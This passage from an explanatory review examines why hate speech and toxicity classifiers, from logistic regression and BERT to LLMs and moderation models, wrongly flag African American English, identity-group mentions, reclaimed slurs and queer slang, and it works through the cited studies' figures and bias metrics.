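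The experiment shows that annotators can label the same words differently when they know more about the author. It does not show how well they would judge dialect unaided, because Sap and colleagues told them in the instructions that the N-word with a final "a" and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. Some annotators may simply have followed this advice, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much the gap in flagging would shrink.

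*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE and free of swearing. They also answered questions about their politics and about racism, free speech and "correct" English. People who agreed with more racist statements were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the beliefs predicted whether people found these posts offensive.

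Beliefs had a much larger effect on ratings of anti-Black posts, such as one whose author dislikes Black doctors. People who held more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51).

In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE that could contain swearing. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The difference was larger for posts containing the N-word with a final "a". But Black and white annotators did not rate AAE posts differently in either experiment, although the researchers had expected them to. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore change the labels less than telling all annotators what the words mean in AAE.

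### From labels to false positives

To see what a classifier learns from these labels, Sap and colleagues trained a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) with GloVe word vectors on each dataset and tested it on tweets from the same source. Their results are often cited in discussions of BERT, which they did not test, but they report that other classifiers gave the same findings in preliminary experiments.

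In the table below, each error rate is the share of tweets that the classifier gave a label, among those that the annotators did not give that label. "Rude" stands for "offensive" in the Davidson data and "abusive" in the Founta data.

| Training data | Test tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly called rude | Wrongly called hate | Wrongly called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
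| | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Founta and colleagues | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 30.5% |

On the Davidson data, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, yet it wrongly called AAE tweets offensive five times as often. Annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets as offensive, so a classifier that tends to predict "offensive" is right about most of those tweets but wrong about many of those they had not. The opposite error was more common for White-aligned English. In the Founta data, 30.5% of White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam were classified as normal, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

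The 46.3% figure needs some care because the tweets counted as "not offensive" in the Davidson data include hate speech. About three quarters of the tweets that Mozafari and colleagues' BERT classifier wrongly called offensive in this dataset were hate speech. Some of the 46.3% may likewise be hateful AAE tweets that the classifier labelled merely offensive. The Founta comparison, 26.0% against 4.5%, is more reliable because only about 7% of the tweets without an "abusive" label are hateful.

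Sap and colleagues then applied the same classifiers to two collections of ordinary tweets. In Blodgett's collection, the average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for White-aligned ones. The second collection came from survey participants who had reported their race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American users. In that collection, the average was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. This gap is smaller, as one would expect if many of the African American users rarely tweeted in AAE. But it is based on self-reported race rather than the dialect model, so errors in that model cannot fully explain the higher scores.

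### Five datasets and BERT

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to one or two datasets. They trained a separate logistic regression on n-grams from each of five datasets and compared how often each model flagged AAE and White-aligned tweets. The datasets included a second one by Zeerak Waseem, labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck's team. Mozafari and colleagues later repeated the test with plain BERT, using 10,000 tweets from each group.

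| Training data | Class | Logistic regression: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio | BERT: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.5 | 4.9%, 0.5% | 10.6 |
| | sexism | 8.3%, 4.8% | 1.7 | 16.2%, 5.5% | 2.9 |
| Waseem, activists' labels | sexism | 2.3%, 1.2% | 2.0 | | |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | hate | 4.9%, 1.9% | 2.6 | 5.8%, 2.6% | 2.2 |
| | offensive | 17.3%, 6.5% | 2.7 | 36%, 14.3% | 2.5 |
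| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2%, 2.3% | 1.4 | | |
| Founta and colleagues | hate | 11.1%, 6.1% | 1.8 | | |
| | abusive | 17.8%, 8.0% | 2.2 | | |

The percentages for the two methods are not fully comparable. Davidson and colleagues counted flagged tweets, while Mozafari and colleagues averaged the probabilities that BERT assigned. BERT's results for the Waseem and Hovy data also come from the enlarged version of that dataset, which includes the activists' tweets.

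The gap appears in all five datasets. The activists' labels gave no better result for sexism than Waseem and Hovy's, so expertise in racism and sexism does not seem to prevent the problem. Representing words in context did not prevent it either, since BERT's ratios on the Davidson data are only slightly lower than those of the logistic regression.

The logistic regression labelled AAE tweets as racist half as often as White-aligned ones, while BERT labelled AAE tweets as racist 10.6 times as often as White-aligned ones. BERT's ratio is large partly because it rarely labelled White-aligned tweets as racist. In percentage points, the gap is 4.4 for racism and about 22 for "offensive". The training data still makes it hard to explain why BERT labelled AAE tweets as racist more often, because most of the racist tweets in the data were about Muslims. Mozafari and colleagues found that most of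 the AAE tweets labelled as racist contained words such as the N-word, and suspect that BERT had already learned to associate these words with racism during pre-training.

A newer audit suggests that Twitter data is not the only source of the gap. Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a widely used BERT-base model fine-tuned on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The model gave 10,000 AAE tweets a mean toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for 10,000 White-aligned tweets. The gap was proportionally larger for "identity hate", the label closest to hate speech, with means of 0.046 and 0.005.

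The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was about 0.05, so most scored low and a minority with high scores raised the average. Ghimire also plots a "false positive rate" that is higher for AAE at nearly every threshold, but calculates it by assuming, as he or she acknowledges, that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The plot therefore shows the share of all tweets that toxic-bert would flag.

### Vocabulary or grammar

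The difference in flagging could come from a few swear words and slurs, from other vocabulary, or from grammar. Davidson and colleagues tested two common words. The N-word with a final "a" occurred in 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned tweets, and "b*tch" occurred in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of White-aligned tweets. They then compared only AAE and White-aligned tweets that contained the same word.

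Comparing only tweets that contained the same word removed much of the gap between dialects. The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged nearly every tweet with the N-word in both dialects, labelling 58% of those in AAE and 65% of those in White-aligned English as hate, and almost all the others as offensive. One large difference remained among tweets with "b*tch", of which the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% as hate in AAE and 2.7% in White-aligned English.

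These two words explain at most about a quarter of the overall gap. On the Davidson data, the classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of tweets in White-aligned English as hateful or offensive, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Flagging every tweet that contains either word would add at most about 4.0 points to the AAE rate and 0.7 to the White-aligned rate, a difference of 3.3 points. Other swear words probably explain some of the rest of the gap.

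Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined swearing in general. They fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data, and applied both to 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. They also made copies of about 6,000 tweets with swear words, in which they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

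| BERT trained on | Label | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| | offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta and colleagues | hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| | abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Swear words clearly matter, especially for the "hateful" label in the Founta data, yet the models still flagged more than half of the reworded tweets. Some of the replacements had failed. In a sample of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But even if the model trained on the Davidson data flagged every tweet where the replacement failed, it must also have flagged more than half of the others. Some of these tweets may actually be insulting, and some of the milder words may still resemble abuse. For example, one model still labelled "Brittany dry butt" offensive, and the other still labelled it abusive.

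Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammatical constructions. They used the model trained on the Davidson data to compare the tweets containing each kind with the whole collection.

| AAE feature | Example | Tweets | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | "finna", "we was" | 4,169 | 28.3% |
| Aspect markers | "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% |
| Markers before the verb | "ain't", "done" | 1,893 | 28.7% |
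| Sentence structure | "ain't nobody" | 138 | 25.4% |
| All AAE tweets | | 50,000 | 28.5% |

The rates are nearly the same, and Harris and colleagues conclude that these features have little effect. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it compares AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. A tweet without "finna" or "he be" may contain other AAE grammar that raises its score just as much. They recommend comparing each construction with its equivalent in standard English, but did not do so. Their results also show that removing swear words lowers the scores of AAE tweets, but they did not reword any White-aligned tweets, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the dialects this removes.

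Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that swearing played a smaller role. They counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, film reviews and interviews, and compared the counts with scores from several toxicity and sentiment models. On Twitter, texts with more of these expressions scored as more toxic, and leaving out texts with swear words did not significantly change their results.

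But their dictionary is a crude measure of AAE. Interviews with white speakers from Ohio contained slightly more of its expressions on average (480) than interviews with African Americans (434), so many entries must also be ordinary English words. The best-supported conclusion is that vocabulary, and not just swear words, drives many of the flags, while the effect of grammar is still uncertain.

### Real differences or errors

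Most of these comparisons use unlabelled tweets, so the gaps could partly reflect real differences in abuse. In general,

share flagged = recall × share abusive + false positive rate × share harmless

Take a classifier with the same recall, 80%, and the same false positive rate, 5%, for both groups. If 2% of one group's tweets are abusive and 6% of the other's, then it flags

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.5%

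0.80 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 9.5%

The second group's tweets are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged, even though the error rates are equal. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

The dialect model may itself create a difference in how often tweets are flagged. If it recognises AAE partly by swear words, the tweets it selects will contain more of them than AAE tweets in general. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility and say that settling the question would require reliable labels for both abuse and race.

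Part of the gap for the labels "offensive" and "abusive" could come from how they are defined. If any swearing counts as offensive, a classifier that flags more tweets in a set with more swearing is applying the definition correctly. That definition may still be unfair to people who swear among friends.

Real differences are a much less plausible explanation for hate speech. Davidson and colleagues expected White-aligned tweets to contain more of it, because African Americans are often its targets. Hate is also so rare that most of the flagged tweets must be harmless. On average, only 0.7% of the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were hateful. The logistic regression trained on the Founta data labelled 11.1% of AAE tweets and 6.1% of White-aligned tweets as hate. Suppose that 0.7% of the White-aligned tweets really were hateful and that the classifier caught all of them. Its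 false positive rate for that group would be

(6.1 − 0.7) / 99.3 = 5.4%

The false positive rate could be the same in AAE only if about 6% of the AAE tweets were hateful, which is more than eight times the average Tonneau and colleagues found. With a lower and more realistic recall, that share would have to be even higher. Most of this gap is therefore very likely due to unequal false positive rates.

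Biased labels can distort comparisons that rely on labelled tweets, like the one by Sap and colleagues. For example, if annotators wrongly mark 300 of 1,000 harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier trained on similar labels might flag 270 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700. Its real false positive rate would be 34% (340 of 1,000), but the measured rate would be 10% (70 of 700), because the test counts only the tweets labelled harmless.

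The gaps that Sap and colleagues found could understate the problem if annotators judged AAE tweets too harshly. Their priming experiment supports this possibility, since annotators judged many AAE tweets less harshly when they had more information. The gaps would be overstated if annotators had been too lenient with AAE, but none of the experiments provides evidence of that.

Researchers can check for dialect bias without relying on the dialect model or crowdworkers' labels by comparing sentences that have the same meaning but differ in dialect. Both versions should get about the same score. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API, which at the time used a convolutional network, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE.

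Resende and colleagues scored similar pairs with Perspective API and two open-source Detoxify models. The standard Detoxify model is based on BERT, and the "unbiased" one on RoBERTa.

| Sentence | Perspective API | Detoxify | Detoxify "unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
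| The same with the N-word for "friends", and "neva ina house" | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

"Cant fuhgit you" contains no slur, swear word or insult, yet both Detoxify models give it a toxicity score above 0.5. This shows that spelling alone can cause a false positive. But a few chosen examples cannot show how often this happens, and the models might score any unusual spelling the same way.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) studied a different kind of filter, the safety filters of image generators, and separated the effect of dialect from that of spelling. It compared prompts in five English dialects with prompts containing a similar number of typing errors. The typing errors did not explain the results, which suggests that the filters reacted to the dialects themselves. The effect varied widely. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same prompts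 in standard English, but there was almost no gap for Indian English.

### Large language models

No study appears to have directly tested whether LLMs flag harmless AAE posts as hate speech more often than equivalent posts in standard English. Girón and colleagues' method flagged a post in apparent AAE, but that is only one case. Studies of related tasks do suggest that LLMs are sensitive to dialect.

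*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. It used an LLM to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English, then had the models label both versions as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model.

Some of these changes may be due to the translations, although three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 pairs and mostly found the meanings equivalent. For a stricter test, the researchers translated the standard English versions back into AAE. They then counted only cases where the model gave both AAE versions the same label and the native speakers found the new one natural. Gemma 3 still labeled the standard English version differently in 13% of these cases. This shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that it judges AAE more harshly.

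*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which tested several systems, including GPT models, on recognising emotions in tweets, provides evidence of harsher judgments of AAE posts. The most accurate systems wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in tweets with many AAE features, and wrongly detected joy less often. An LLM that mistakes a friendly AAE post for an angry one may also be more likely to classify the post as abusive, but the study did not test this.

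A similar bias may also enter when developers train LLMs. They often use *reward models*, which score an LLM's answers by how much people are expected to like them, and train the LLM to produce higher-scoring answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on matched texts in AAE and standard English. The reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for AAE texts, and they often gave the AAE version a lower score. An LLM trained with such scores could learn to treat AAE as worse English, though this would not necessarily affect how it classifies hate speech.

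The question matters because prompted LLMs flagged more harmless posts than BERT and RoBERTa did in the comparison by Atil and colleagues. Researchers could answer it directly by asking an LLM whether each version in the 17,479 tweet pairs is hate speech, and counting how often it flags only the one in AAE.

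## Why mentions of identity groups raise the score

Words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", can raise a post's score even when the post is harmless. This is the other well-documented bias, besides dialect bias.

### How a word becomes evidence

Hateful posts usually name the group they attack, while most harmless posts are about something else. Take an invented training set of 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful:

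| Word | Hateful posts with the word | Harmless posts with the word | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "neighbour" | 10 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 10% |
| "gay" | 60 of 1,000 | 40 of 9,000 | 60% |

"Neighbour" is no evidence either way, because 10% of all the posts are hateful. "Gay" is strong evidence, because it is 13.5 times as common in hateful posts (6%) as in harmless ones (0.44%). A simple classifier might start from the overall odds of hate, 1 to 9, and multiply them by this ratio. If the other words in a post are neutral, the odds become

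1/9 × 13.5 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60%. The classifier would flag "I am a gay man", even if annotators had labelled every training post correctly.

BERT can in principle tell harmless uses of "gay" from hateful ones, because it represents the word together with the words around it. But training corrects only mistakes that occur in the training data. If just 40 harmless posts in that data contain "gay", a classifier that treats the word as a sign of hate makes few mistakes for training to correct.

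The first clear account of this problem came from Dixon and colleagues in 2018. They used a convolutional network, not BERT, and trained it on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers then counted how often 51 identity terms appeared in the training data. Some of the results were:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
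|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). The ratios for rare terms are uncertain, since 0.03% of the data is only about 38 comments.

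To test whether the imbalance caused the high scores, Dixon and colleagues trained a second network with 4,620 extra harmless passages that contained the over-represented terms. A third network got 4,620 random passages. They tested all three on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Their measure adds up how far the false positive rate for each term *t* lies from the overall rate:

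Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

The total was 74.1 for the original network, 77.7 with random passages and 52.9 with targeted ones. A single network's total cannot exceed 51 for 51 terms, so these totals probably combine the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, although correcting it this way removed less than a third of the gap.

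Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators review the highest scores first and then publish the harmless comments, those containing "gay" may appear sooner.

### Any group, or some groups more than others

The claim that naming any identity group raises the score is easy to confuse with the claim that naming one group raises it more than naming another. A classifier that gave "I am Christian" and "I am Muslim" the same high score, well above "I am tired", would fit only the first claim.

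Training data can lead a model to give higher scores to comments that mention identity groups, and to raise the score more for some groups than for others. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments from online forums, and crowdworkers marked which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. Overall, 8.0% of the comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women, 15.0% for men, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for gay people.

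Every template sentence in the test by Dixon and colleagues names a group, so the test can compare groups but cannot show whether naming a group raises the score. Showing that requires posts that name no group.

### The AUC measures

Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures based on AUC, the probability that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one. The measures differ in whether each post comes from the "subgroup", the posts that name a particular group, or the "background", all other posts.

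- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmful and harmless posts that both name the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless posts that name the group with harmful posts that do not. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful posts that name the group with harmless posts that do not. A low value points to missed hate against the group.

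Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these scores:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Names Muslims | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.40 |
| Does not name Muslims | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 |

Each measure here involves four pairs of posts. The harmful post scores higher in all four pairs for subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC, so both are 1.00. For BPSN AUC, the pairs are 0.85 against 0.70, 0.85 against 0.40, 0.60 against 0.70, and 0.60 against 0.40. The third pair is in the wrong order, so

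BPSN AUC = 3/4 = 0.75

The overall AUC is high, at 15/16 or 0.94, but no single threshold works for all the posts. At 0.5 the classifier flags a harmless post about Muslims, and at 0.8 it misses a harmful post about something else. The perfect BNSP AUC doesn't rule out bias either, because a classifier that raises every score for posts about Muslims will easily catch the hateful ones.

A smaller shift might leave all three AUCs at 1.00. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the *average equality gap*. For harmless posts, it is the probability that a random post from the subgroup scores higher than a random post from the background, minus 0.5. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no shift in either direction. In the example it is 0.5, because both harmless posts about Muslims score higher than both harmless background posts.

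They used these measures on template sentences to compare the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model with the sixth, which developers had trained to reduce this bias.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 1 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
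| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| male | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. Subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so the model could tell toxic from harmless sentences about gay people, but it scored nearly all of them too high. The sixth version mostly corrected the ranking, but the gaps for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian" shrank only slightly, and the gap for "black" grew. Harmless sentences with "male" or "straight" scored lower than average, which supports the claim that mentions of some groups raise the score more than mentions of others.

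On the real comments, both versions also tended to score harmless discussion of identity too high. The effect was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people.

Researchers have since applied the three AUC measures to hate speech classifiers, but they combine the groups differently. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) averages the scores over identity terms. *HateXplain* (2020) uses a power mean over ten communities:

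M_p = ((1/N) Σ m_s^p)^(1/p)

Here *m_s* is the score for community *s*, and a negative *p* gives more weight to low scores. If nine communities score 0.90 and one scores 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.86, which can hide the one badly served group, but the power mean with *p* = −5 is 0.73.

### Looking inside a fine-tuned BERT

These measures show that scores differ, but not which words a classifier relies on. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) examined this in BERT-base models fine-tuned on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and on the Stormfront data.

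Their method estimates a word's importance by hiding it. Take the invented post "My Muslim neighbours brought soup". A language model first replaces the words around "Muslim" with other plausible ones, to produce several versions of the post. For each version, the program calculates *s*, BERT's raw score for hate minus its raw score for non-hate, with "Muslim" visible and then hidden. The importance of the word is the average difference:

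importance = average of [s(visible) − s(hidden)]

If the differences in three versions are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6, the importance is their average, 1.0. Varying the context helps separate the effect of "Muslim" itself from the effect of combining it with particular neighbouring words.

In the Gab model, the 20 most important words included many slurs, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". Stranger entries such as "nitrous" and "nihon" may be there because BERT splits words into pieces, and these words share pieces with the N-word.

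Kennedy and colleagues then ran the classifiers on New York Times articles, which they assumed contained no hate speech outside quotations. Each article contained at least one of 25 group words, or of 10 for the Stormfront models. The Gab model flagged 22% of the articles. This alone does not prove that the group words were responsible, since the articles may have discussed violence or prejudice. The training procedure also counted each hateful Gab post ten times as heavily as a harmless one, which encourages flagging in general. A better test is what happens when the group words are deleted from both the training and the test text:

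| Trained on | Group words | F1 on test posts | Recall on test posts | Times articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | kept | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2% |
| Gab | deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2% |
| Stormfront | kept | 55.4 | 54.4 | 7.7% |
| Stormfront | deleted | 54.6 | 57.0 | 7.5% |

On the Gab data, deleting 25 identity terms removed more than half of the false positives. It also lowered recall, because detecting hate speech often depends on whom a post attacks. On the Stormfront data, deletion made almost no difference to BERT, although it cut the share of articles flagged by a word-count classifier from 33% to 19%. BERT can therefore learn to rely less on identity terms than a simpler classifier does, depending on the training data. The 25 terms were among the highest-weighted words in a word-count classifier trained on Gab, so other identity terms may cause fewer errors.

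### Necessary and sufficient words

A single importance score can mean two different things. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with the sentence "I hate women". The word "women" should be *necessary* for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not *sufficient*, because most sentences about women are harmless.

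The group word's necessity was measured by how often the classifier stopped flagging a sentence when that word was replaced, sometimes along with other words. Its sufficiency was measured by how often the classifier still flagged the sentence when the group word was kept and other words were replaced. The replacements came from a version of GPT-2 trained only on harmless posts, because otherwise the model might have generated new abuse around the word "Muslims", which a good classifier should flag.

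One study fine-tuned six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using either the hate label alone or a broader abuse label. It calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the group targeted.

| Training data and label | Women: sufficiency | Women: harmless flagged | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: harmless flagged |
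|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit posts, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit posts, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Sufficiency predicts false positives very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 12 pairs. The table also shows that five of the six BERT classifiers flagged harmless sentences about Muslims far more often than those about women. The exception is the abuse classifier trained on the Davidson data, perhaps because so many of the offensive tweets in that dataset contain insults for women. The exact percentages may be unreliable because they are all multiples of 1/45, so each is probably based on only 45 sentences. It is also odd that three classifiers have identical results.

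Low necessity for identity terms leads to a different error, flagging hostility toward objects. "Women" and "Muslims" were least necessary for the abuse classifier trained on the Founta data, which flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The two words had the highest necessity scores for the hate classifier trained on Reddit posts, which flagged none of these sentences.

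SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a single importance score, missed some of these differences. It gave "Muslims" nearly the same importance in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although one classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flagged 22%.

### Reclaimed slurs

People often mention their own group, and some do so with words that outsiders use as insults. A *reclaimed slur* is one that members of the targeted group use without contempt, for example to express pride or friendship. The same sentence may be friendly from one author and hateful from another, so a classifier that receives only the text has little basis for distinguishing the two.

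For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into them. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if not. The annotation instructions account for some of this difference, because most of their criteria for harm applied only to authors outside the group.

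Dorn and colleagues then tested five models. The clearest results come from 464 posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for example by using "us". The published recall figures imply that only 15 of these posts were harmful. Precision and F1 are bound to be low with so few harmful posts, so the table instead gives approximate false positive rates, calculated from the published precision and recall.

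| Model | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 15 | 59% |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 9 of 15 | 48% |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 of 15 | 45% |
| Mistral | 11 of 15 | 28% |
| Perspective API | 7 of 15 | 18% |

The comparison puts Detoxify at a disadvantage because the researchers built the templates from tweets that Detoxify had rated as highly toxic. The LLMs had no such disadvantage, but two of them still flagged about half of the harmless posts. Stating in the prompt that the author belonged to the group did not change how often LLaMA 2 flagged harmless posts. Adding four worked examples with explanations lowered that rate to about 15%, and the model still flagged 11 of the 15 harmful posts. An ordinary fine-tuned encoder cannot benefit from such instructions.

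The particular slur also affected the LLMs' scores. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' labels.

Group members do not always agree on what is harmful. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judged 300 posts containing the N-word, an anti-gay slur or "b*tch". Agreement within each community was low, at 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Dorn and colleagues report a much higher 0.76, but their annotators gave the same answer only 76.7% of the time. The 0.76 and the 76.7% could both be right only if almost no agreement arose by chance, which is implausible with three possible answers.

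Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not. For the N-word and the anti-gay slur, Perspective API's scores were closer to the answers that assumed the author was an outsider.

### Queer slang

Classifiers also flag community slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. A version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, flagged 31.2% of them, while a simple FastText classifier flagged 7.8%.

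This does not mean that FastText captures the meaning of the slang better. Veloso and colleagues also tested four classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless examples. The false positive rates below are calculated from the classifiers' precision and recall.

| Classifier | Harmful examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 80% | 31% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 55% | 12% |
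| Detoxify | 55% | 13% |
| FastText | 29% | 6% |

FastText flagged few harmless examples mainly because it flagged few examples of any kind. HateBERT had the highest F1, 0.76, but also by far the most false positives. The study did not test ordinary sentences from the same sources, so it cannot show how much of the 31% is due to the slang.

"Throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly, and "drag family" scored about as high as some reclaimed slurs. So did "c*nty", which is a compliment in queer slang. Much of this vocabulary comes from Black and Latino drag communities, so dialect bias and identity-term bias may affect the same people.

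### Newer moderation systems

Distinguishing reclaimed slurs from hateful ones has recently become a separate task. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) and *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describe entries in a multilingual competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs.

LLMs have not yet solved the problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on the same 300 posts. None reliably agreed with the community annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Explaining in the prompt how reclaimed uses differ from hateful ones changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

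The weak results for Black communities may partly reflect the labels, since annotators agreed least about the N-word. Three of the four moderation systems also did not directly judge whether a slur was hateful. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard classify whether a text is unsafe or harmful, and ShieldGemma gives the probability that it breaks a written policy. The researchers counted a warning from LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard, or a ShieldGemma probability above 0.5, as a judgment that the slur was hateful. The general-purpose models were all much less capable than the best LLMs of late 2026, which might do better.

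## What hand-written test cases reveal

In tests on real posts, some labels may be wrong, and posts about different groups may also differ in other ways. Researchers can largely avoid both problems by writing the test sentences themselves. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known set of this kind, with 3,728 short cases in English.

### How HateCheck works

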